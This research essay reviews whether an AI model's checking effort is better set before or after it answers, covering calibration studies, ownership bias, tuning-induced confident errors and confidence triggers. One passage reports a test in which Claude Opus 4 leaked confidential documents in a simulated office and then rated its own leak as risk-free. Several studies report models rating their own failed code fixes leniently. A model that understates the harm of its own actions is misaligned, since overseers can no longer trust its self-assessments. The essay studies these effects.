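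The October paper also sorts 200 wrong answers by cause. When a model had invented facts, its confidence averaged 84% before it answered and was still 76% afterwards. Answering did little to help the model recognize those errors, and a rule that triggers a check when confidence falls below 70% would miss many of them.

### How much could a model tell from the question alone?

A model's stated percentage may not reflect all the information the model has computed about whether its answer is right. To test this, Kale trained *linear probes* on the open models' activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability, here the probability that the answer is right. One set of probes used activations from the prompt that asked for confidence before the answer, and another used activations from the prompt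 that asked for it afterward. Kale trained the probes on answers marked right or wrong and tested them on other questions.

Kale then trained another predictor that also used only the early activations, but its target was the late probe's probability instead of whether the answer was correct. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Subject | Stated after answering | Early probe | Early predictor trained on the late probe | Late probe |
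|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.66 | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.62 | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On all three subjects, a probe that read the model's activations before it answered predicted whether the answer would be right at least as well as the confidence the model stated afterwards. The probe had the advantage of being trained on marked answers. Still, a developer who can read the activations and mark some answers may gain more from such a probe than from asking the model how sure it is after it answers.

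The predictor trained on the late probe did better again, although it had no more evidence than the early probe when it ran. A likely reason is that the late probe's scores are a less noisy guide to the model's chances than a mark of right or wrong on one answer, just as the success rate over 32 attempts is less noisy than the result of one. Kale reports that this method recovered 66% of the difference in AUROC between early and late probes on facts, 59% on logic and 32% on maths. The averages in the table give 58%, 72% and 53%, presumably because Kale averaged the shares differently.

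Part of the explanation is that Kale set the models to pick the most probable token every time, so the same prompt always gave the same answer. Answering added computation but no outside evidence, so it makes sense that some of the results of answering could be predicted before the model answered. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, also advise developers to give a model enough computation before trusting the confidence it states.

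The early predictors worked on new datasets within the same subject, but didn't reliably work across subjects, for example when trained on factual questions and used on maths. Their main advantage, that they take less computation, also matters less here than in other uses. Kale estimates that late confidence takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as early confidence, but most of the extra goes into producing the answer, which a system that decides whether to check needs anyway.

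### Longer tasks

The clearest evidence against waiting comes from coding. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which AI agents make substantial changes to real software. For each task, one copy of a model read the code and estimated the chance of success before any work began. Another copy saw the finished change and estimated the chance that it was right. Neither copy could see the test results.

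| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The early estimate ranked the tasks better for all three models, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In one case, the early copy gave a 45% chance of success because the task needed an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The later copy was shown a plausible change and gave it 82%, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the finished work drew attention away from the task's difficulty. Telling the later copy to look for bugs removed the disadvantage for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT.

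The two estimates may still be more useful together. Taking the higher of the two for each task gave an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, slightly better than either estimate alone, but it didn't help Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Results for newer models are also mixed. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models control a character in a simulated home, with tasks such as washing its face and then eating bread. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or made the character drop an object without an error message. Each model predicted which parts of the task it would complete before starting, and reported which it had completed afterwards. The reports were more accurate than the predictions for all eight models, but the AUROC of the models' confidence rose for five and fell for three. For example, GPT-6.1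 Terra's rose from 0.74 to 0.86, while GPT-6 Luna's fell from 0.87 to 0.81.

These two results are compatible because the model made a new judgement at the end. If the model corrects its obvious mistakes, it will be wrong less often, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for it to recognise. A trigger would then have fewer errors to catch but might miss a larger share of them.

### What people can tell in advance

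People also tend to judge their chances of being right more accurately after answering. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, gave 97 volunteers anagrams to solve, with 20 seconds for each. A word then flashed for about a third of a second, and the volunteer had to say whether it was the solution. One group rated their confidence after deciding, another after seeing the word but before deciding, and a third before seeing the word. The analysis covered 86 people, mainly because it excluded those who had done little better than guessing.

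Confidence predicted accuracy in all three groups, but most strongly among people who had already decided. For them, each step up a four-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 1.9, compared with 1.5 for people who had seen the word but not yet decided, and 1.3 for those who hadn't seen it. The difference between 1.9 and 1.5 suggests that confidence predicts accuracy better after deciding than after only seeing the word, but it only just reached significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.046).

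Advance judgements did worse than later ones in two studies of perception. In Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), *Metacognition about the past and future*, people saw two circles of dots and chose the one with more. They rated their confidence after every choice and, on every fifth trial, also predicted their success before the dots appeared. Among the 39 people analysed, the predictions had an AUROC no different from 0.5, the chance level, while the later ratings did clearly better. People were about equally overconfident in their predictions and their ratings.

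The predictions were likely to score low on this task. Fleming and colleagues kept the difference in the number of dots constant for each person, which made every trial about equally hard. The most sensible forecast was therefore nearly the same on every trial, and a constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5.

Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, found much the same in 26 people who had to detect whether one of six striped patches had a higher contrast than the rest. When people rated their confidence after a single trial, a rise of one standard deviation in confidence went with 1.8 times the odds of being right. When they rated it before the trial, the figure was 1.08, which was not significantly different from 1. People with higher average confidence did tend to be more accurate,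 even when they gave their ratings in advance. So they had some idea of how good they were at the task, but showed little sign of knowing beforehand which trials they would get right. Otomo and Kawachi caution that their result doesn't prove that people lack this ability.

These two perception studies offer little evidence about a budget set from the question, because their participants hadn't seen the dots or patches when they made their predictions. A model that sets such a budget has read the question and can tell an easy sum from a hard proof. The participants were more like a developer who fixes the effort before any prompt arrives. The anagram study is closer to the model's situation, and its participants' advance confidence did predict accuracy. But even the people who hadn't seen the proposed word had spent 20 seconds on the anagram, so they were more like a model that has done some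 reasoning than one that has only read the question.

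## Does seeing its own answer distort a model's judgment?

The case for deciding how hard to check after seeing the answer assumes that seeing it doesn't distort the model's judgment. Several experiments suggest that models rate an answer more highly when it appears in the conversation as their own. This could be a strong reason to set the amount of checking before the answer exists, or only a reason to hide the answer from whatever judges it, which a system can do at any time.

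### Showing and hiding the first answer

A language model can use an earlier exchange only if the text of that exchange is in its prompt. Researchers can therefore record a model's answer and confidence, then ask again with the answer either present or removed, a comparison that isn't possible with human volunteers because they can't be made to forget their answers.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) built an experiment on this fact in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The model had to choose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two answer letters, rescaled to be calibrated.

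A second prompt then repeated the question. It showed Gemma's first answer in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. The prompt also included advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers made up this adviser and had it agree with the first answer, disagree with it, or give no answer. Gemma then gave its final answer. The researchers tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of display, advice and stated accuracy.

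| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Changed its answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Adviser gives no answer | about 12% | 0% |
| Adviser agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the average, because the three kinds of advice were equally common.)

Most of the gap between 32.5% and 13.1% comes from cases in which an adviser disagreed. A model that checks its own work usually has no adviser, so the middle row is closer to our question. In that row the gap is smaller, but Gemma never dropped an answer it could see in 12,000 trials (right-hand figure).

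That alone doesn't prove that its judgment got worse. With the answer hidden and no advice, Gemma had no new information, so its changes came from random sampling and small differences in the prompt, which needn't make the answers more accurate. The confidence scores are better evidence of distortion. Without advice, an ideal reasoner would have kept the same confidence in the first answer. Gemma's confidence was on average within 0.001 of that ideal when its answer was hidden, and 0.21 too high when it was shown. With that much inflation, an answer that deserved 0.70 would score about 0.91, above the threshold of 0.865 in our earlier example.

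Hiding the answer didn't always bring Gemma closer to the ideal, though. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 0.30 too low if that answer was hidden, but only 0.09 too high if it was shown. Gemma overreacted to disagreement, changing its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, and seeing its own answer partly offset this. A developer who hides the first answer but passes on a critic's objection may replace one bias with another.

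### Is it the answer or its author?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the letter it saw. They had it pick the even number out of two, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still using the question, at least when the question was that easy. The bias was about as large for invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, which is evidence against the explanation that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the network.

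The most informative test changed only the stated source of the first answer. The researchers told Gemma that it came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2% of the time when it was shown, which is not a significant difference.

This is hard to defend as good reasoning. A second model's answer is partly independent evidence, so it should count for at least as much as Gemma's own, which rests on knowledge Gemma still has. Favoring an earlier answer does make sense if it came from reasoning the model can no longer see. This happens with some reasoning models, because the system removes their earlier thinking and keeps only the reply. But Gemma answered these questions with a single letter, so there was no earlier reasoning to remove.

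GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from OpenAI, and a larger Gemma 3 also stuck to their answers more when they could see them. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. No one seems to have published a rerun of this comparison between shown and hidden answers on models from 2026, but related experiments have included newer models than these.

### The same answer in the user's turn

Chat models receive a conversation as turns marked as the user's or the assistant's, and the assistant's turns hold the model's own earlier replies. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either a user turn or an assistant turn and asked the model how likely it was to be right. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. They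 also tested GPT-5.2.

The table shows how much confidence rose when the answer was in the assistant's turn instead of the user's.

| Confidence measure | Six open models (average) | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Seven-step scale, "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

The paper calls this *ownership bias* and reports that it raises confidence by up to 26%. The proposed remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking the model how confident it is. This requires no retraining, and in the six open models it lowered expected calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the measure.

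However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put all four options into the assistant's turn, one at a time, including three that the model would normally have rejected. The test therefore measures the effect of attribution more than any attachment to an answer the model chose. It also exaggerates the benefit to calibration. Three of every four answers were wrong by design, so anything that raises confidence in every answer will tend to worsen calibration in this test. The models' own answers were right 58% to 83% of the time, so lowering confidence in those would help less and could even make the models underconfident.

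In two of the three comparisons, one prompt used the phrase "your answer" and the other used "the answer", so wording may explain part of the rise in confidence. P(True), the comparison without that difference, showed the smallest rise in the open models. But confidence also rose, by 8 to 20 points on average, on three further sets of questions where the prompt contained a single answer and no list of options.

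### Do wrong answers gain the most?

If seeing its own answer raised a model's confidence by the same amount every time, a rule that triggers checks when confidence is low would still work almost as well, because the developer could raise the threshold to match. The rule would work less well if confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, because confidence would then be a weaker guide to which answers are wrong.

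Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found this pattern in code. They had models write fixes for software bugs and rate how likely each fix was to be correct, then ran the software's tests. When a model rated a fix in a new conversation, with the code in the user's turn, its ratings separated working fixes from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. The ratings of failed fixes rose more than those of working ones.

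All ten models in the study, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the bias in at least one setting, though not in all. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating made no consistent difference.

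Khullar and colleagues also tested attachment separately from attribution. A model rated every option in a multiple-choice question, picked one, and then rated them all again. Models rated the option they had picked higher the second time, and a general effect of placement can't explain that increase.

When the code was in the user's turn, telling a model that it or another model had written the code moved average ratings by no more than about half a point out of ten. This seems to conflict with Gemma's behaviour, which changed completely when the researchers credited its answer to another model. Both results could be true if a label can cancel the bias but can't create it. Until someone tests that directly, moving the answer to a new conversation is the safer remedy.

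Developers generally shouldn't expect an AUROC of 0.99 even with a separate judge. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the judge of the finished change was also a separate copy of the model that hadn't written the code, yet it did little better than chance and rated a plausible but broken change highly. Using a separate judge removes ownership bias, but a convincing wrong answer can still mislead any judge.

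*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers related evidence about correcting errors rather than rating them. It compares how models respond to the same error in their own output and in outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites its average "blind spot" rate as 64.5% for 14 open models without special reasoning training. This is roughly the share of errors that a model could correct in outside text but missed in its own. Models corrected more of their own mistakes when a word such as "But" or "However" was inserted after the error, so they already had some ability to correct mistakes they had been missing.

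### What a stated confidence measures

This bias may affect some confidence signals more than others. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

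The probabilities of the answer tokens showed no such gap. In the four models that answered without reasoning, they were also better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right (0.49).

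A trigger based on a stated percentage therefore partly measures whether the model would defend its answer. The study never hid the answer from the model, so it can't show that seeing the answer causes this. Token probabilities aren't always a better trigger. In models that reason first, stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons, probably because much of these models' uncertainty is in their reasoning rather than in the final letter.

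### Does long reasoning lock in an early guess?

A model might also commit to an answer before stating it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a "hypothesis lock-in" account of overconfidence. In this account, the first few tokens of the reasoning commit the model to a guess. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the reasoning tends to support the guess, and the accumulating support raises the model's confidence. In the pure form of the account, more reasoning raises confidence without changing the chance that the guess is right.

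Hiremath and Hiremath tested this on 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 each night. The answer is 8, because the frog gets out on the last day before it can slide back. Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions with four different amounts of reasoning. The confidence column below is the sum of their reported accuracy and reported gap.

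| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

These numbers are evidence against the account. The model was most overconfident when it didn't reason at all, and least overconfident when it reasoned most. Accuracy rose by 28 points between those two conditions, so the first guess didn't determine the outcome. Confidence started at 95%, so it had almost no room to rise.

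The calibration errors can't be right either, if they come from the same answers as the gaps. ECE averages the size of the gap in each bin, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel, as they can in the overall gap. ECE must therefore be at least as large:

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)\Bigr| = \bigl|\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc}\bigr|$$

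An ECE of 0.044 is impossible with a gap of 0.493. Also, only 42% of the responses were usable, and the authors warn that uncertain answers may have been more likely to drop out. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to believe that long reasoning causes overconfidence.

A model can commit to an answer early, but this doesn't happen in most errors. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports a test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. The researchers stopped its reasoning at several points and measured which option it favoured. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was already ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead. In the other two thirds, the model settled on the wrong option only in the second half of its reasoning. The test covered only errors, so it doesn't show whether the model settles on right answers any later.

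Early confidence may still be a useful warning sign. According to *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), a model that relies on a shortcut is confident from the start and uses the later steps to justify an answer it has already selected, whereas its confidence builds more gradually when its reasoning is sound. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) links early commitment to more flaws in the reasoning. Training that penalised early commitment reduced these flaws without lowering accuracy.

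Reasoning can also undo confidence, as it did in the flu problem from Finlay and colleagues. When a model does commit to an answer early, that commitment is in its reasoning as much as in the answer. A checker that sees the reasoning but not the final answer would probably still be influenced by it.

### Confident people

People show a similar pattern. In *Confidence Drives a Neural Confirmation Bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020), volunteers judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, then saw more dots and could decide again. Brain recordings suggested that volunteers who had been confident in their first choice took in new evidence that supported it and barely processed evidence against it.

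Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, asked 34 people which of two circles was larger. A marker then reminded them of their choice or, in half of the trials, showed another person's choice instead. The researchers analysed only the trials with the reminder, in which people then saw the same circles again and made a second choice. People changed their minds in 12.0% of trials when their confidence had been high and 20.5% when it had been low. Confident people were more likely to keep their first choice even after the researchers controlled for the difference in size and whether that choice was right, so people who were confident in a wrong choice tended to keep it.

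The researchers analysed only trials that included the reminder, and people would have remembered their choices anyway. The study therefore shows that confidence predicts persistence, but can't show that seeing the choice causes it. Persistence is also sensible when confidence is a good guide to accuracy. *Confirmation Bias Is Adaptive When Coupled With Efficient Metacognition* (Rollwage and Fleming, 2021) makes this point in its title. A confidence trigger also depends on confidence being a good guide.

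People don't always discount contrary evidence. Boldt and colleagues (2025) found the opposite weighting in another task. Making a choice can improve judgment as well as bias it. In the anagram study by Siedlecka and colleagues, confidence predicted accuracy best among people who had already decided.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have a procedure for a closely related problem, and the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter (2015) recommend it to other sciences in *Blind Analysis*. Before a team analyses its data, software alters the result, for example by adding a secret number to it. The team then chooses which data to exclude, looks for bugs and decides when the analysis is finished, all without knowing the true result. It removes the alteration only after these steps, and publishes whatever result comes out.

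Deciding in advance how hard to check an answer guards against uneven scrutiny. Scientists tend to look harder for mistakes in a surprising result than in one they expected. Richard Feynman's example was the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan's early value was slightly too low, and later measurements rose gradually to the right one over several experiments. Feynman thought that researchers who got a value far above Millikan's searched for reasons to reject it, but didn't search as hard when their value was close to his.

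A confidence trigger scrutinizes answers unevenly by design, because it checks an answer only when something about it looks doubtful. This can make sense, since surprising results are wrong more often. In physics, though, a measurement is supposed to be evidence independent of what people already believed, and selective checking biases it towards that belief. For a system that only has to get each answer right, uneven checking is a problem when the system's confidence is a poor guide to its errors.

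In a blind analysis, the team also doesn't have to decide on every check before the data arrive. It can look at the altered data, find something odd and add a test, as long as it makes those decisions without seeing the result.

### When to fix the effort and when to hide the answer

A program can use token probabilities to decide how hard to check an answer after the model writes it, without introducing ownership bias. The model produces those probabilities as it writes, so it doesn't have to review its own answer. The probabilities may still reflect an early commitment in the model's reasoning, but setting the checking budget in advance wouldn't change that reasoning either.

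A stated percentage or P(True) is open to this distortion if the model gives it in the same conversation as its answer. The developer can instead ask in a new conversation, with the answer in the user's turn. This takes more computation because, as Khullar and colleagues point out, follow-up questions in the same conversation can reuse work the model has already done. The decision about how hard to check can still come after the answer.

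Fixing the effort in advance has a clearer advantage when the model would otherwise decide whether to check in the middle of its own work, as Claude does within the effort level a user has set. The model then judges its work in the same context in which it produced it, and the evidence from code suggests that a model judging this way is most lenient towards its own failures. A rule that sends every finished change to a test or a separate reviewer means the model no longer makes that decision.

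Deciding in advance how much to check does not remove bias from the check itself. Gemma never changed an answer it could see unless an adviser disagreed, so more checks without that disagreement would not have helped. Whether the amount of checking is set before or after the answer, the checker should start without seeing the first answer or the reasoning behind it. This removes the first answer's influence, though a fresh attempt can still repeat the same mistake.

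## How many errors escape a confidence trigger?

A confidence trigger by definition misses every error where the model's confidence is above the threshold. Experiments have to establish how many of these errors there are, what kind they are, and how much extra checking it would take to reach them.

Suppose a developer has marked a sample of answers on both sides of the threshold. Let *A* be the number of right answers above it and *B* the number of wrong ones, and let *C* be the number of wrong answers below it and *D* the number of right ones. Three figures then describe the trigger:

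$$\text{missed-error share}=\frac{B}{B+C}\qquad \text{error rate of unchecked answers}=\frac{B}{A+B}\qquad \text{share checked}=\frac{C+D}{A+B+C+D}$$

A trigger may send nine in ten wrong answers for checking, yet a quarter of the answers it leaves unchecked may still be wrong.

### Confident errors about facts

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed counts. It compares five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair has a *base model*, trained only to continue text, and an *instruction-tuned* version, trained further to follow instructions and answer questions as an assistant. The models answered 22,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities (1 divided by the perplexity), and the threshold was 0.95.

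The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and their tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many. The last three columns below, calculated from the paper's counts, describe a trigger that checks every tuned-model answer scoring under 0.95.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Missed-error share | Unchecked answers that are wrong | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
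| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 10.5% | 24.8% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 12.8% | 25.6% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 4.9% | 10.7% | 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 4.8% | 10.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 16.5% | 23.5% | 60% |

The tuned Mistral-7B got 12,971 questions wrong, and 1,366 of those answers had a confidence score of 0.95 or higher. A trigger that checks every answer scoring below 0.95 would miss only about a tenth of the errors, but it would have to check three quarters of all answers. One in four of the answers it let through would still be wrong. A lower threshold would require fewer checks but miss more errors.

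A system that checked the same number of Mistral's answers at random would do worse overall but would reach most of the confident errors:

| | Confidence trigger | Random checking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 16,730 | 16,730 |
| Errors reached | 11,605 (89.5%) | about 9,762 (75.3%) |
| Confident errors reached | 0 | about 1,028 (75.3%) |

Random checking reaches 1,028 confident errors but misses 2,871 other errors that the trigger would have reached. It's the better choice only if reaching a confident error is worth at least about 2.8 times as much as reaching any other error. That could be true if the system shows users its confidence, since people are more likely to act on a wrong answer marked 97%. If they see only the answer, the model's confidence makes no difference to the harm.

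Whether these confident answers should be checked depends on the model. In the earlier example, a check was worthwhile when an answer's true chance of being right was below 0.865. Mistral-7B's confident answers were right only 75% of the time, so they should all be checked, provided that a check repairs confident errors as often as others. Confident answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo were right 89% of the time, so skipping the check would be correct, even though about 5% of these models' errors would escape.

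These percentages are uncertain because the paper reports more than one set of counts. Another breakdown gives the tuned Mistral-7B 1,630 confident errors instead of 1,366. With those counts, the trigger would check 52% of answers and miss 14% of errors, and 15% of the unchecked answers would be wrong. A separate test of Mistral's high-confidence answers found that 74.6% were right, which agrees with the first set. The two sets differ even more for Qwen3-8B, at 1,768 and 924 confident errors.

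### How much of this comes from tuning?

Tuned models usually receive questions in a chat format that base models don't use, so the format might explain some of the tuned models' confidence. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three tuned models questions without the chat format.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
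| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

By these counts, removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen and 85% in Llama, although the paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the models' weights. Without it, the tuned models still made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models, so tuning matters, but less than the headline figures suggest.

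Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama model through its published training stages. The base version made 63 confident errors. Training on example conversations raised this to 258, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised it to 621, and a final stage that rewarded verifiably right answers raised it to 852. Confident right answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6% of all questions. As a result, the error rate among confident answers roughly tripled, from 4% to 13%, while the number of confident errors grew more than 13-fold. The error rate matters more for a trigger because it determines how far the developer can trust the answers that go unchecked.

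The proposed explanation concerns the second stage, which used *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Let Δ measure how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and let β be a positive constant. With σ as the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the training loss and its slope are

$$L=-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)\qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)<0$$

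The slope is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss slightly, even when the model has no knowledge that would justify preferring one answer. Huang and colleagues therefore capped the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was less certain. After eight passes through the training data, the model trained with the cap made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than the 2,409 made with ordinary DPO. After a single pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The model had made 1,615 confident errors before either kind of training, so the cap mostly prevented additional ones and did little to reduce those caused by earlier tuning.

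### Can another signal find the confident errors?

Sampling the answer again often fails to catch confident errors. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question with moderate randomness, 68.4% of the confident errors repeated the same wrong name. In a test of Mistral, the right answer appeared in only about 7% of the new samples. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in tuned ones. Semantic entropy did much better on the grade-school maths problems described earlier, so it may fail mainly on questions that test recall.

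Above the threshold, the original token probabilities still help somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones. Among answers that scored at least 0.95, they did so with an AUROC of 0.66 in Mistral and 0.72 in Qwen3-8B. Linear probes on Mistral's activations reached about 0.8. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also supports using a probe. On biomedical questions, Ministral 8B gave some wrong answers with such low entropy that a threshold set for a strict error target still accepted too many of them. Adding a probe brought the error rate closer to the target.

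Huang and colleagues also tested five remedies that don't require retraining, on a set with equal numbers of confident errors and confident right answers. They prompted the model to admit uncertainty, asked it to review its answer, sampled it several times, contrasted the outputs of different layers, and made it abstain when its entropy was high. The paper reports that none of these methods removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors when required to keep at least 97% of the right answers.

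Reviewing the answer removed 6.8% of these errors in Mistral and 6.0% in Qwen3-8B. In a Llama model trained with DPO it removed 99.5%, but only because the model withdrew almost all its answers, including 98% of the right ones.

The 97% requirement makes sense when a model must either answer or abstain, because every right answer it withholds is lost. A right answer sent to a checker usually survives, so a system that checks answers can tolerate many more false alarms. A looser entropy threshold removed 42% of Mistral's confident errors but only 16.5% of its confident right answers. Applied to the full set of questions, a second trigger with those rates would check about 1,260 more answers. About 570 of them (46%) would be wrong, nearly twice the share expected from choosing confident answers at random. The low ceiling on these remedies therefore applies to abstention under a strict limit,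 and is much weaker evidence of how many errors a better trigger could catch.

### Newer models and other tasks

The models in that study are small by current standards, and evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* measured how often judges were confidently wrong about whether a text contained a hallucination. Four of the judges were *decision models*, which return a probability for each verdict without writing any text. They made 10% to 30% of their errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above. GPT-6 Luna, used in the same way, made 47% of its errors in that range, and GPT-6 Sol, which writes out its own probability estimate, made 69%.

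To compare confidence triggers fairly, a developer has to set them to check the same share of answers. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of its decisions, so a trigger at that level would check only 12% of them and reach 31% of the errors. A decision model called clef was that confident in only 25% of its decisions, so a trigger at the same level would check 75% of them and reach 90% of the errors. GPT-6 Sol's trigger misses far more errors mainly because it checks far fewer decisions, so the gap doesn't show that its confidence is the least useful.

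A trigger can also improve accuracy while missing many errors. Handing off the least confident decisions, as described earlier, beat the best single decision model on three of the five types of hallucination, by 1.9 to 3.3 points of balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on texts with and without hallucinations).

Other frontier models often state confidence levels near the top of the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six labs to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When the relevant evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 90 or more to 118 of its 123 answers, including 22 of its 26 errors. Checking only the answers rated below 90 would have found four errors in five checks and missed the other 22. Across the six labs, about half of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more after a provisional re-marking, and the share was higher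 before it. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) found that wrong answers from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average confidence above 0.91.

Some models rate their confidence only on a coarse scale. In *FirmCORe* (2026), a test of reasoning about which companies might work together, Qwen3.6-27B labelled 90.2% of its Chinese answers "high confidence". Of those, 31.9% were wrong by a strict standard that required four fields to match. Even if every other answer was wrong, the high-confidence answers would still account for about three quarters of the model's errors.

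Frontier models aren't overconfident on every task, though. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which of several answers came from a teenager. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of only 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time, with an average confidence of 64%. In the buried-evidence test, Sol's confidence had averaged about 98 on the answers in its top band. Sol's averages on the teenager task don't show whether it was less confident in its errors than in its right answers. But the difference between the two tasks suggests that a developer can't apply a measurement of overconfidence from one task to another.

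The strongest evidence for triggers comes from *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), which tested a model that, like the decision models, doesn't write text. In biology, the model's accuracy was 85.2% on all answers and 97.1% without the 40% it was least confident in. A trigger that checked that 40% would reach about 88% of the errors. In cybersecurity, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 78.9%, so the same trigger would reach about 65% of the errors.

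At the other extreme, a trigger can do worse than chance. In *EVADE*, Raiaan and Fahad (2026) gave an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three sets of questions about medical images and let it abstain when its confidence was low. On one set, SLAKE, it answered 46% of the questions with 59.6% accuracy, compared with 70.7% when it answered them all, because it abstained mostly on questions it would have got right. A trigger using the same scores would check 54% of the answers but reach only 36% of the errors. Abstaining also lowered accuracy slightly on VQA-RAD, but raised it from 63.9% to 68.0% on PathVQA.

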